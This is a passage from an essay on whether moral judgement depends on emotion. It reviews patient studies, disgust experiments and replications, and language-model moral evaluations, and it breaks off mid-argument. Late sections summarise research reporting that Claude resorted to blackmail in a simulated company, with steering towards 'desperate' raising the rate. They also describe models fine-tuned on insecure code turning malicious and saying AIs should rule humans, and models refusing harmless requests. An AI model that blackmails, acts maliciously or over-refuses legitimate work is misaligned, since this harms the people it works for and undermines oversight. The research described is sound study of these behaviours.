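Each of these groups lacks only part of what other people feel. Pain-insensitive patients grieve, and people with alexithymia have emotions that they can't name. Psychopaths get angry and want things for themselves. Patients with ventromedial damage react strongly in some situations. In an experiment where one person proposes how to divide some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing, these patients reject insultingly low offers more often than healthy people do, apparently out of anger. No researcher has tested a person who feels nothing, and such a person might not survive infancy without hunger, pain or fear.

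The patients whom Koenigs and colleagues tested had another advantage over a purely logical machine. They were all injured as adults, after decades in which they could feel guilt and pity. Beethoven wrote his late quartets when he was deaf, but he had learned to compose while he could hear. Similarly, a man who felt sorry as a child when he hurt people may have learned from this that hurting people is wrong, and may still know it after a stroke leaves him unable to feel pity. His normal answer about abandoning a baby would show that he doesn't need the feeling for each judgement, but not that he could have learned to judge without it.

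In 1999 Damasio's group described two adults who had suffered the same damage before they were 16 months old, when they had learned little morality. Both lied and stole without remorse. Unlike patients injured as adults, they had trouble with moral reasoning, and approached dilemmas mainly by asking how to avoid punishment. *The neurobiology of moral sense* reports that damage before the age of 16 can lead to severe antisocial behaviour that persists despite repeated attempts to correct it. In 2014 Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues found that people injured in childhood endorsed selfish harms, such as killing an annoying boss, and that the problem was worse in those injured earlier.

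This suggests that people need the region more to learn morality than to apply what they have learned. It is weaker evidence that they need feeling, because the same children also had difficulty learning from consequences in general. A child who can't connect an action with the trouble it led to will struggle to learn any rule, whether or not she feels sorry for the people it protects. If Damasio is right that markers can be unconscious, she might lack a way to store evaluations, and the sadness or guilt that normally comes with them might not be essential.

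Psychopathy provides a different test because it usually begins in childhood. Psychopaths therefore probably learned their morals with shallow emotions, yet their moral judgements as adults are close to normal. But young offenders high in psychopathy have broader problems with moral reasoning than their adult counterparts do, according to *Do juvenile offenders have different morals?*, an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. The article suggests that the adults may do better because their moral reasoning matures with age, or just because they get better at giving the answers that other people want. If the first explanation is right, people with little guilt or empathy can learn to judge fairly well, only more slowly.

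## Experiments that change feelings and measure moral judgements

People with brain damage or psychopathy differ from others in more than their feelings, so their different moral judgements could have several causes. Psychologists can largely avoid this problem by changing a feeling in ordinary people for a few minutes. They randomly choose whom to disgust, give everyone the same story about a wrong act, and ask how wrong it was. If the disgusted people are reliably harsher, something the experimenters did to them must be responsible, because everyone judged the same act.

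Most of these experiments use disgust, which makes a more useful test than anger. People usually get angry when they think somebody has done wrong, so making them angry may require them to make a moral judgement first. A rotten smell disgusts people even if nobody is to blame for it. This disgust is incidental, meaning that it has nothing to do with the story they are judging.

### Disgust by hypnosis

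In *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe*, Wheatley and Haidt (2005) hypnotised 64 people who were easy to hypnotise. They told half the participants that they would feel a pang of disgust whenever they read the word "take", told the other half the same about "often", and told everyone to forget the instruction. The participants then read six stories, including one about second cousins who sleep together, one about a man who eats his dead dog and one about a corrupt congressman. Each story had two versions that meant the same thing. For example, the congressman either "will take bribes" or "is often bribed". Everyone read three stories with their own disgust word and three without it.

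The researchers analysed the 45 people who had forgotten the instruction. On a scale from 0 to 100, these people rated the acts 74 for wrongness on average when the word was present and 65 when it wasn't. The cousins' rating rose from 43 to 68 with the word, but the rating for the man who ate his dog was about the same either way. The hypnosis seems to have worked, because when assistants later asked "Would you like to take a cookie?", people whose word was "take" took about half as many cookies as the others.

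A second experiment found a smaller difference, 73 against 70, which was statistically significant on only one of the two tests the researchers used. It also included a story with no wrongdoing. Dan, a student council representative, picks discussion topics that will interest both professors and students. Without the disgust word, people gave him an average of 3 for wrongness. With it, they gave him 14, and some invented reasons, such as that he seemed to be "up to something".

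Wheatley and Haidt took this to show that people can have a gut reaction first and look for reasons afterwards. But neither result shows that a flash of disgust can reverse a moral judgement. Dan's average rating of 14 out of 100 is still close to "not at all wrong", and the congressman's rose from 79 to 91, so people who already thought bribery was wrong came to think it somewhat worse.

### The bitter drink

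In 2011 Kendall Eskine, Natalie Kacinik and Jesse Prinz, who holds that emotion is part of moral judgement, reported a much larger effect. They gave each of 57 people water, a sweet berry punch or Swedish Bitters, a herbal drink that most people find revolting, and asked them to judge the same six stories. Those who drank the bitters judged them far more harshly than either other group.

Psychologists measure such differences with a number called $d$. To calculate it, they subtract one group's average rating from the other's and divide by the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical person's rating lies from the group's average. If the standard deviation is 14 points, a difference of 14 points gives a $d$ of 1. Eskine and his colleagues' results give a $d$ of 1.09 for bitters against water and 1.22 for bitters against punch. These are very large effects for a sip of a bitter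 drink, and only 15 of the people they analysed had drunk the bitters.

Other experimenters disgusted people with a fart smell, a filthy desk, a recording of someone vomiting, or the scene from the film *Trainspotting* in which a drug addict searches a foul toilet. Some found that disgust made people judge more harshly, some found this only for certain people or acts, and others found no effect. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, pooled 50 of these experiments, 19 of them unpublished.

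The last column of the table below converts each $d$ into the chance that a randomly chosen disgusted person judges more harshly than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group, if ratings follow a bell curve. If disgust made no difference, the chance would be 50 per cent.

| Experiments | $d$ | Chance that the disgusted person is harsher |
|---|---|---|
| Bitters against water, 2011 | 1.09 | 78% |
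| All 50 experiments | 0.11 | 53% |
| The 31 published ones | 0.17 | 55% |
| The 19 unpublished ones | 0.03 | 51% |
| The published ones, corrected for publication bias | −0.01 | 50% |

The correction accounts for journals' preference for striking results. Results vary more among small experiments than large ones, but if journals published them all, about as many small experiments would overshoot the true effect as undershoot it. The published small experiments were mostly on the high side. A standard procedure estimated that ten low results were missing, and when it filled them in, the effect vanished. Such procedures depend on assumptions about why the results are lopsided, so the estimate of −0.01 isn't exact. But the unpublished experiments, which needed no such correction, also found almost no effect.

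Nearly all the experimenters had checked that their participants felt disgust, so a failure to disgust them can't explain this result. Landy and Goodwin regard 0.11 as an upper limit. People who watch the addict in the toilet may disapprove of him, and people whom an experimenter seats at a greasy desk may disapprove of the experimenter. They would then already be inclined to condemn when they read the stories, and the disgust itself might have had no effect.

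### Repeating the experiments

In the pooled results, experiments using taste and smell had larger effects than those using pictures or imagination. But that difference depended heavily on the bitter-drink experiment, so Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, repeated it 11 times at universities in the United States and Europe, with 1,137 people. They told participants that the study was about how arm movements affect thinking, and had them swallow each drink in one go.

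The people who drank the bitters rated them nearly 6 out of 7 for disgust. Yet their average wrongness rating was 71, compared with 69 for people who drank water and 71 for people who drank punch. The small difference between bitters and water was statistically significant in some analyses, but people who drank bitters were not significantly harsher than people who drank punch in any of them. If drinking something pleasant has the same effect, disgust can't be the cause. The original experiment had also suggested that bitters had a special effect on political conservatives. The team found no good evidence of this, though it had few conservatives to test.

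Defenders of the effect can argue that a feeling influences judgement only when people don't realise where it comes from, because someone who knows that a drink is making her feel sick can set the feeling aside. The results give this some support. Among participants who hadn't guessed the experiment's purpose, those given bitters judged more harshly than those given water, averaging 72 to 68, but those given punch also averaged 72. FORRT's *A Bad Taste in the Mouth*, an entry in a database of replications, lists this study as the only attempt to repeat the 2011 experiment and records it as a failure.

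A smell experiment had a more positive result. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scents of right and wrong*, had 36 students in Guangzhou judge six acts on three occasions, two weeks apart, while an open bottle in front of them smelled of fish, strawberries or nothing. Half the acts were cruel, such as stepping on a kitten's tail, and half were impure, such as drinking urine. The students condemned cruelty more when they smelled fish than when they smelled strawberries, but the smell made no difference to how they judged impurity.

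One influential theory predicts the opposite, because it connects disgust specifically with impurity. The experiment also compared fish with strawberries, so the strawberries may have made the students milder. When Li and colleagues tested 93 children aged three to six, they found an effect only in those aged four to five. An effect that is missing in both younger and older children may well be chance, and I would want to see a larger experiment before relying on either result.

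### People who are easily disgusted

Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined 512 results from 72,443 people and found that those who are more easily disgusted tend to condemn acts more severely. The correlation was 0.23, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. On the same scale, the effect of disgust in the pooled experiments was about 0.06.

The larger number comes from far more people, but it doesn't show that disgust makes anyone judge more harshly. Strictness may make people more easily disgusted, because someone who cares how others behave will notice unwashed colleagues and dog mess on the pavement, and so feel disgust more often. A third factor may also produce both traits. Political conservatives, for instance, tend to be more easily disgusted and, in some conditions, more punitive.

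Moral judgements may also cause disgust. In one experiment, people who were offered an unfair share of some money by another player made the face that people make at a nasty taste. Psychologists disagree about whether such a face reveals disgust or only signals disapproval. If it does reveal disgust, the judgement could come before the feeling, just as Kant thought moral judgement comes before the feeling of respect.

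If being easily disgusted does make people stricter, it might do so slowly, so the correlation and the failed experiments needn't conflict. A child who often felt disgusted might acquire strict opinions over the years and keep them even on days when she felt no disgust. Emotion Researcher's *Four Unwarranted Assumptions about the Role of Emotion in Moral Judgment* warns that there is little evidence that lasting emotional traits and momentary emotions affect moral judgement in the same way.

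### Feelings about the act itself

The disgust experiments count strongly against the claim that any passing feeling steers people's moral verdicts. They provide much less evidence about integral affect, the feelings that the act itself causes. People may be good at ignoring a bad taste in the mouth and still rely on their anger at the man by the stove. Similarly, someone with a ringing in her ears can still tell that a piano is out of tune, but she relies on hearing the piano to do so.

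The results therefore weaken some sentimentalist theories more than others. Researchers had presented incidental disgust as some of the best evidence that emotion drives moral judgement, and they have lost most of that evidence. But Prinz thinks disapproval is a lasting disposition, which a drink would be unlikely to change. Kauppinen thinks feelings justify moral beliefs only when people respond to the facts and set aside irrelevant influences, so the finding that people can ignore a bitter drink fits his view.

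Integral affect is much harder to test. An experimenter could make people angrier at the man by saying that he burned the child for longer, but this would also give them a better reason to condemn him. Showing them a photograph of the burn would give them more information about the injury. A good experiment would have to change the feeling without changing what people know about the act.

Even that would test only whether adults use their feelings when they make moral judgements. Nearly all the participants had learned right from wrong before their feelings changed, like people who suffer brain damage as adults. To find out whether feelings teach people morality, researchers would have to change children's feelings over much of childhood, which no ethics committee would allow.

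### Causing and dulling pain

Xiao, Zhu and Luo (2015), in *Experiencing Physical Pain Leads to More Sympathetic Moral Judgments*, found that pain made people judge less harshly, whereas disgust, which is also unpleasant, supposedly makes them harsher. They had Chinese students hold a hand in icy water for as long as they could, or in warm water for 90 seconds. The students then read a well-known dilemma about Heinz, whose wife is dying. A druggist is charging $2,000 for a drug that might save her, ten times what it cost him. Heinz can borrow only half the money, so he breaks in and steals the drug.

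In both experiments, with 128 and 120 students, those who had been in pain judged the theft more favourably. Whether Heinz's wife was in great pain or dying painlessly made no significant difference, so the students weren't just reacting to a mention of pain like their own. The two groups in the first experiment reported similar general moods, which makes mood a less likely explanation.

Xiao and colleagues think that pain made the students more empathetic. In the second experiment, however, students' approval of the theft was related to how much they said they had imagined themselves in Heinz's position, and hardly at all to how much concern or distress they said they felt. A rationalist could welcome this, because imagining someone's position is one way of finding out what reasons he has. Pain may have helped the students understand Heinz's situation without their feelings about it determining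 their judgement. Both experiments were small, and given the history of the bitter-drink research, a result from a single team needs repeating.

In 2015 Markus Rütgen and his colleagues tried reducing pain. They gave people a pill with no active ingredient and told them it was a powerful painkiller, which makes many people feel less pain (placebo analgesia). These people also reported less empathy when they saw someone else receive a painful electric shock, and brain regions that are active during one's own pain responded less. A drug that blocks the body's natural opioids removed the effect on empathy, which suggests that people use some of the same brain processes to feel their own pain and to empathise with other people's.

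In 2022 Helena Hartmann and others found that people who had taken a fake painkiller also made less physical effort to spare another person pain, although the experiment didn't reproduce the drop in empathy. Neither study measured whether participants thought hurting someone was wrong. A person might make less effort to help and still condemn whoever gives the shocks just as strongly, as the externalist would expect. Asking people who have taken the pill whether giving the shocks is wrong would come close to the experiment we need, because taking the pill gives them no new information about the act.

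### Sharing the victim's pain

Patil, Calò and colleagues (2017), in *The behavioral and neural basis of empathic blame*, studied integral affect more directly. Suppose a woman puts white powder in a friend's coffee, believing it is sugar, but it is poison and the friend dies. Although she meant no harm, people tend to blame her more than if the powder had been sugar. The researchers thought that empathy for the victim might explain this.

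They scanned 42 people who read stories of this kind and then rated how acceptable the act was and how much blame the person deserved. They had first identified regions in each participant's brain that responded to videos of people in pain. When a story ended in harm, participants with more activity in these regions judged the person who caused it more harshly. But the same regions respond to many things besides other people's pain, and in this experiment they were about as active when a story ended harmlessly. The scans also can't show whether the activity came before the judgement. Deciding that someone was to blame may have led people to dwell more on the victim.

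Another of the team's experiments did change the feeling, by telling some participants to share the victim's pain and giving others no such instruction. Those told to share the pain wanted more punishment for people who had caused harm by accident, but they didn't rate the acts as more wrong. The difference between these two effects narrowly missed statistical significance. The instruction also makes people think about the harm for longer, so the extra punishment might come from attention rather than feeling. If the result holds up, it suggests that empathy has more influence on how much people want to punish the culprit than on whether they think she did wrong.

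### Drugs, time pressure and mental load

Drugs can also change an emotional response without changing the facts. In 2010 Molly Crockett and three colleagues gave healthy volunteers citalopram, an antidepressant that increases the activity of serotonin, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells. On other occasions the volunteers took a placebo or a drug that acts on a different chemical. After citalopram, they were less willing to call it acceptable to kill one person to save several, but only in dilemmas where the killing was direct and emotionally striking. They also rejected fewer unfair offers of money. Patients with ventromedial damage are more willing than healthy people to call such killings acceptable, and they reject more unfair offers.

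The researchers concluded that serotonin makes people more averse to harming others, and the effect was stronger in people who scored high on empathy. This is better evidence than a bitter drink provides, because the drug seems to have changed the response to the harm itself. But the experiment was small, and serotonin affects much besides emotion. The drug may also have given harm more weight in the volunteers' decisions without making them feel worse about it, just as a programmer could give harm more weight in a consistent agent's decisions by changing a number.

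Many experimenters have interfered with people's thinking instead of their feelings. The psychologist Joshua Greene proposed that people refuse to push the man off the footbridge because of a fast, automatic reaction, and accept the sacrifice when slower, deliberate reasoning overrides it. If he is right, people who have to answer in a few seconds, or remember a pattern of dots while they answer, should accept fewer sacrifices, and people told to think carefully should accept more.

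A meta-analysis from 2024 combined 68 of these studies, with 14,003 participants. It included only studies that asked people what was right or acceptable, rather than what they would do, which avoids a weakness of much of the research on patients. The effect was in the direction Greene predicted, but it was tiny (0.06 on a scale much like $d$) and not quite statistically significant. It was no larger in dilemmas like the footbridge, where the automatic reaction should be strongest, and correcting for publication bias brought it to −0.02. In studies that had confirmed that their manipulation worked, there was a small effect of 0.11.

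This counts against a simple picture in which feeling leads people to reject an act and reasoning leads them to accept it. But it doesn't show which of them produces the verdict, because people under time pressure can still reason quickly, especially about a kind of case they have considered before, and people who think for longer can go on feeling horrified.

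## Moral verdicts and emotion concepts in language models

People put moral questions to language models every day and get verdicts back, and nobody has shown that the models feel anything when they give them. Language models may therefore be subjects that have never felt anything, which studies of patients couldn't provide. They still aren't purely logical machines, because they learned by predicting text that people wrote, and many of those people were angry, ashamed or in pain. If a model condemns the man at the stove, this may show that a system can produce the verdict without feeling anything, but the verdict might still depend on other people having minded being burned.

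A model's statements about its own feelings are poor evidence of whether it has any, because it was trained on text in which many people describe theirs. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* calls the tendency to see a mind behind fluent text "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds.

### How good the verdicts are

The philosopher Joshua May told UAB Reporter (2026) that in recent studies many ordinary people preferred an AI's moral reasoning to that of the Ethicist column in the *New York Times*.

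Kilov and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and early 2025 on twelve short cases from published collections. The models and members of the public answered the same five questions about each case: which features matter morally, how much each matters, why, what follows, and what else one would need to know. 590 people then compared pairs of answers. No model did significantly worse than the public on any question, and GPT-4o did better on four of the five. These results are more impressive because the researchers had picked the best human answer to each case, but they acknowledge that the judges may have responded partly to style.

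Published cases are easier to judge because the writer has already left out irrelevant details, such as the weather and the wallpaper, and used morally loaded words like "steal". Nearly everything left in the case matters. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluated models' ethics and found only one that made a model pick out what mattered from a raw stream of information.

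For their second experiment, Kilov and colleagues therefore prepared twelve new cases without morally loaded words and with irrelevant details mixed in. Three of the six models now did significantly worse than the public at identifying what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, with a score of −0.35 on a scale where the public's answers count as 0. A score of $\beta$ means that judges prefer a model's answer to the public's with probability

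$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta}}$$

The figure for Claude is about 41 per cent, so the gap was real but modest. Professional philosophers did no better than the public on any question. Either ordinary people reason well about morality, or the judges couldn't recognise expert moral reasoning.

A larger study from the same laboratory, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026), was more favourable to the models. It tested eight newer models on 1,000 cases, first without distractions and then with them. The distractions were irrelevant details, an unrelated conversation, or a short, often emotional story placed before the case. The models listed the morally relevant features each time, and a program measured how similar the two lists were in meaning. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but hardly changed what the features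 were.

This method doesn't require people or another model to grade the answers, but it assumes the answers to the clean cases were good. Other models also wrote the cases, which may make them easier to interpret than real situations. A competent judge's answer should change when something relevant changes, and a test of stability can't show whether it does.

Researchers also disagree about how well models reason once they know what matters. For a test called MoReBench, philosophers wrote criteria for a good analysis of each of 1,000 dilemmas. According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, models met 77.5 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 41.5 per cent of those about logical reasoning. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* objects that the philosophers and the models did different tasks. When three leading models wrote criteria too, they covered 84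 to 89 per cent of the points in the philosophers' lists.

A small model, Llama 3.2 3B, also covered 81 per cent, although its own analyses of the dilemmas had scored only 54. If a weak reasoner can list most of the right considerations, doing so doesn't take expertise. The result shows that models have absorbed what people regard as morally relevant, but it is weaker evidence that they can weigh one consideration against another.

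### Performance and competence

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, February 2026), Haas and colleagues argued that tests of this kind mostly measure moral performance, not moral competence. Such tests can show that a model's answers are acceptable, but not that it gives them for the right reasons. A model trained on every textbook dilemma and the accompanying commentary can perform well by imitating the commentary. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem, as *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* explains.

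The difference matters in practice because an imitator will fail when it meets a case unlike any in the books. May, who worked on the *Nature* paper, therefore thinks testers should write questions that no model has seen, including some designed to mislead a model that guesses what people want to hear. They should also vary both the morally relevant and the irrelevant details of each case. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but a competent judge would accept it when planning a surprise party, and wouldn't change the verdict because the lie was told on a Tuesday instead of a Monday. Even good tests would not settle whose standards to apply, since moral customs vary between cultures.

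Models have often failed the easier half of this test by responding to things that don't matter. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' answers. May and his co-authors mention models that gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple choice. People's moral answers also depend on wording, so inconsistency doesn't by itself disqualify a judge, but the label on a case should not affect the verdict.

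Models can also fail to respond to things that do matter. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Lazar describes an experiment in which users asked for help getting round rules that were absurd, unjust or illegitimate, where helping would harm nobody. OpenAI's models refused these requests at nearly the same high rate as when refusing was justified. Grok distinguished between the cases almost as poorly, but tended to help rather than refuse. Claude and Gemini did noticeably better. Lazar blames the way companies train models to obey rules, and thinks the models are capable of telling the cases apart.

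Another of his laboratory's experiments gave models a test that a consistent agent would easily pass. The researchers wrote "ladders" of seven statements, each describing a better outcome than the last, and had models choose between each rung and an unrelated outcome. If a ladder runs from saving one life to saving a thousand, for example, a model should choose the higher rungs more often. On the researchers' measure of coherence, the best models scored between 70 and 80 per cent, and a model that hadn't yet been through the later stages of training scored 10 per cent. So language models don't have the stable ranking of outcomes that defines a consistent agent, though the later training seems to bring them much closer to it.

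May doesn't believe current systems have moral competence. Lazar thinks reasoning well about a single written case is "either solved or solvable" and that coherence across cases is the harder problem. These opinions are closer than they sound, since a model that reasons well about each case separately may still have no stable basis for its verdicts. Neither May's tests nor Lazar's require the model to feel anything.

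### Adding an emotion to the story

Feelings unrelated to an act barely affect how wrong people think it is. Models may be easier to sway. Shaw and colleagues reported in 2026 that unrelated emotional passages could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases. Kilov and colleagues used the same passages in their larger study and found that the models still listed the same relevant features. Both results could be right, because a model might list the same features but weigh them differently.

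Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, took 4,678 contested situations from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. A model rewrote each situation twice, once adding a pleasant emotion and once adding an unpleasant one. For example, a parent completely cuts a teenage daughter off from the internet, "feeling relief" in one version and "feeling sadness" in the other. Seven models rated every version for moral acceptability, from 1 (a clear violation) to 7 (entirely acceptable or praiseworthy). Four people rated 100 of the situations in the same way.

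| Who rated the situations | Average change with a pleasant emotion | Average change with an unpleasant emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Four people | +0.20 | +0.25 |

Both of the largest changes come from the same small model. Saim and Jiang's conclusion that models are swayed in a way that people aren't holds mainly for the smaller models. The average changes for GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash were no larger than those for the four people, although the people tended to be more lenient when the narrator felt bad. Four people are also too few to show much about people in general.

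The researchers then used 1,008 claims about what people deserve, arranged in groups of four. In one group, it is reasonable to expect your boyfriend to take you to dinner because it's your anniversary or your birthday, but not because his brother has died or because you cheated on him. Adding an emotion sometimes led a model to rate the unreasonable claims above the reasonable ones. With an unpleasant emotion, this happened in 20 per cent of groups for Llama-3.1-8B, the highest rate for any model, and in 3 per cent for GPT-5.1.

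The bitter drink changed how the judge felt, whereas in these experiments the narrator has the emotion, and a narrator's emotions can be evidence about what he did. Remorse made the models more lenient even though it is unpleasant, and relief sometimes made them harsher. A thoughtful reader might respond in the same way, since someone who feels relieved may have expected to get into trouble. That wouldn't excuse a model for approving of a dinner after an affair, but it means the shifts needn't come from anything like a mood. A closer equivalent of the drink would change the model's own internal state and leave the story unchanged.

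### Finding emotion vectors in Claude

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, did something like this. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. When such a model reads a piece of text, each of its layers turns every word or part of a word into a long list of numbers, called an activation. The researchers looked for patterns in these numbers that correspond to emotions:

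1. They listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate".
2. They had Claude write 1,200 short stories for each word, twelve on each of 100 topics, in which a character feels that emotion.
3. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations within each story. They skipped the first few dozen words, because the emotion might not be apparent yet.
4. For each emotion, they averaged over all its stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions.
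5. They removed patterns that were also prominent in emotionally neutral text.

Before the last step, the vector for an emotion $e$ is simply

$$v_e = \bar{a}_e - \bar{a}$$

where $\bar{a}_e$ is the average activation for stories about that emotion and $\bar{a}$ is the average for all of them. The vector for "desperate" is therefore the direction in which the model's activations move when a text is about desperation and not some other emotion. Researchers can measure how strongly a new text activates the vector. They can also add the vector to the activations while the model is running and see what changes, which they call steering.

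The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a cheerful user says he has just taken some Tylenol and all his pain is gone, and asks for help getting more. The vector for "terrified" was more active when he had taken a dangerous dose of 8,000 milligrams than when he had taken 1,000. The user wasn't frightened in either case, so the vector seemed to reflect the danger he was in.

The vectors vary most along a direction that runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. This direction accounts for only 26 per cent of the variation between them, but it correlates at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are (their valence). So Claude represents the positive and negative sides of emotions, whether or not it feels them. Sofroniew and colleagues would expect even a simple program that compares word meanings to recover a similar structure.

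### Steering Claude's preferences

To test whether the vectors affect the model's choices, the researchers wrote 64 activities and asked Claude which it would prefer in each possible pair. They presented every pair in both orders, for a total of 4,032 comparisons, and used the results to calculate an Elo score for each activity, as is done for chess players. The activity "be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, putting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583.

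They then measured how strongly each activity's description activated each emotion vector. Activities that activated "blissful" tended to score high (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to score low (−0.74). But this might only mean that descriptions of pleasant activities activate "blissful", while something else determines the model's choices.

The researchers addressed this with a steering experiment. They added an emotion vector to the activations for half of the activities, left the other half alone, and repeated the comparisons. "Blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been level with another would win about 77 per cent of their comparisons after steering with "blissful" and about 15 per cent after steering with "hostile". Across all 35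 vectors tested, those that had correlated more strongly with preference in the first experiment also changed preferences more when added (r = 0.85).

This resembles the experiment in which hypnotised people felt disgust at the word "take", because in both cases the experimenters attached an emotion, or a representation of one, to particular words. It also has the problem that makes integral affect hard to test in people. Adding "hostile" to the words for an activity may lead the model to represent the activity as hostile. The model would then be choosing based on a different description, and its attitude to any particular activity might not have changed.

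The vectors also affect behaviour. In a simulated company, Claude sometimes resorted to blackmail. Goldenberg and Gross (2026) recount in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that steering towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised the blackmail rate from 22 to 72 per cent, and steering the other way reduced it to zero. A machine's representation of an emotion can therefore have serious effects even if the machine feels nothing.

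Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns functional emotions and say that they "do not imply that LLMs have any subjective experience of emotions". They found no lasting state in the model's activity corresponding to Claude's mood. The vectors mostly reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the current phrase, whether it belongs to the user, a fictional character or the assistant. They also expect the same method would find vectors for hunger and soreness, which nobody thinks a language model has.

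Anthropic was studying its own product, so its employees chose both the tests and the examples. Other researchers can't repeat the steering experiment on Claude without the company's help, because Anthropic doesn't publish the numbers that make up the model. They can study models whose makers do publish them, such as Meta's LLaMA. Saim and Jiang cite work by Di Palma and colleagues, who found that LLaMA models contain information about whether a text is positive or negative. This supports the idea that models represent valence but doesn't replicate the effects on preference.

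The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross don't think that the vectors amount to emotions, even in a functional sense. One of their reasons is that brain scans haven't shown a consistent pattern for each human emotion. The activity varies between people and occasions, so a consistent vector for fear seems to them more like the concept of fear than like being afraid. This objection seems inconclusive. Averaging over 1,200 stories would produce a consistent vector even if individual cases varied a good deal, and a machine might perform the functions of fear more uniformly than a brain does.

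Goldenberg and Gross's stronger argument is that Claude's vectors influence its next words as any other feature of the text does, without reorganising how it processes everything else. Fear, by contrast, narrows a person's attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last until the danger has passed. Goldenberg and Gross don't require a body or conscious feeling for emotion, and say they would accept that a model had emotions if researchers found this kind of lasting reorganisation.

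Even if they are right, the vectors might still be part of how Claude evaluates things. Lazar asks whether sentimentalism would gain support if models' moral judgements depended on functional equivalents of emotions. The experiments on preference don't settle this, because choosing between activities isn't the same as judging an act wrong. A more direct test would suppress the vectors for anger, guilt and compassion while the model judged the man at the stove. If the model condemned him just as firmly and gave the same reasons, its verdict wouldn't depend even on representing those emotions.

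### From bad code to general malice

Other research suggests that models also group conduct into good and bad. In 2025 Jan Betley and his colleagues trained language models on the narrow task of writing code with security holes without telling the user. Some of the models' answers to unrelated questions became malicious. For instance, they gave dangerous advice or said that AIs should rule over human beings. When the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class, the models didn't turn malicious. So the code alone can't have been responsible. The models seem to have turned malicious because writing the code amounted to betraying the user.

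Other researchers have since produced similar effects with bad medical advice and reckless financial advice. Some have found a direction in a model's activations that they can strengthen to cause the general malice or remove to reduce it.

The models apparently learned from human writing, without being explicitly taught, that insecure code and contempt for humanity are both bad, so training them towards one also moved them towards the other. This learned direction may differ from the valence of the emotion vectors, since grief is unpleasant but not wicked. It might not represent badness as such. Lazar describes a theory in which a model begins as a mixture of the many characters in its training text, and later training makes one of them dominant. Since a villain would write treacherous code, training on it may have selected a villainous character.

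On either explanation, the models had learned a broad distinction between decent and malicious conduct without, as far as anyone knows, feeling anything. But having the distinction didn't incline them towards decent conduct, and a modest amount of training was enough to push them the other way, much as a flipped sign did with GPT-2.

### Giving up points to avoid pain

If a model felt pleasure and pain, it might give up other things to get pleasure or avoid pain. Researchers have looked for such trade-offs in animals. Hermit crabs that receive small electric shocks inside their shells are less likely to abandon a good shell than a poor one, which suggests that they weigh the shock against the shell's quality rather than just reacting by reflex.

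Geoff Keeling and his colleagues adapted the idea for language models in 2024. They told each model to score as many points as possible in a game. In some versions, they added that the option with the most points would cause it pain, and in others that an option with fewer points would give it pleasure. They varied the stated intensity of the pain or pleasure. Several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, maximised their points when the intensity was low but, in at least one version of the game, mostly gave up points once the intensity passed some threshold. Others, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro, avoided the pain however mild it was.

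The researchers only stipulated the pain in the game, and they didn't claim that the results showed sentience. Behaviour is also much weaker evidence of feeling in a model than in a crab, because the model was trained on thousands of accounts of people going to great lengths to avoid pain. It could use them to work out what someone in its supposed position would do. The results still show that a model can treat pain as bad, and severe pain as worse, when it decides what to do.

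A later experiment, by Valen Tagliabue and Leonard Dung in 2025, relied less on words about pain. It compared the conversation topics models said they preferred with their behaviour in a virtual environment, where they could move between topics and the researchers could attach costs and rewards to the choices. Stated preferences and behaviour often agreed, though how closely depended on the model and the conditions. This agreement is better evidence that some models have preferences than a single answer would be. But a consistent agent that by definition feels nothing would also accept costs to get what it ranks higher.

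## Whether a verdict without feeling is a moral judgement

A language model that gives up points to avoid pain behaves as if it judged pain to be bad. We can't determine whether it makes a moral judgement by observing more behaviour of this kind, because philosophers disagree about what a judgement requires besides behaviour. Some say that a judge must understand the harm, others that she must be moved by it, and others that she must be answerable for what she says. A machine might meet one of these requirements and not another. For example, it might understand why burning a child is wrong but not care, or it might reliably pull the child away even though nobody could sensibly blame it for being too slow.

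### Moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one but has no experiences. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, asks whether such a creature could be a moral agent. It would give to charity and apologise to people it had hurt, but it would never have felt pain, pleasure or guilt. She thinks that algorithms are like this in the respects that matter, since they already help to decide who gets hired or jailed. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

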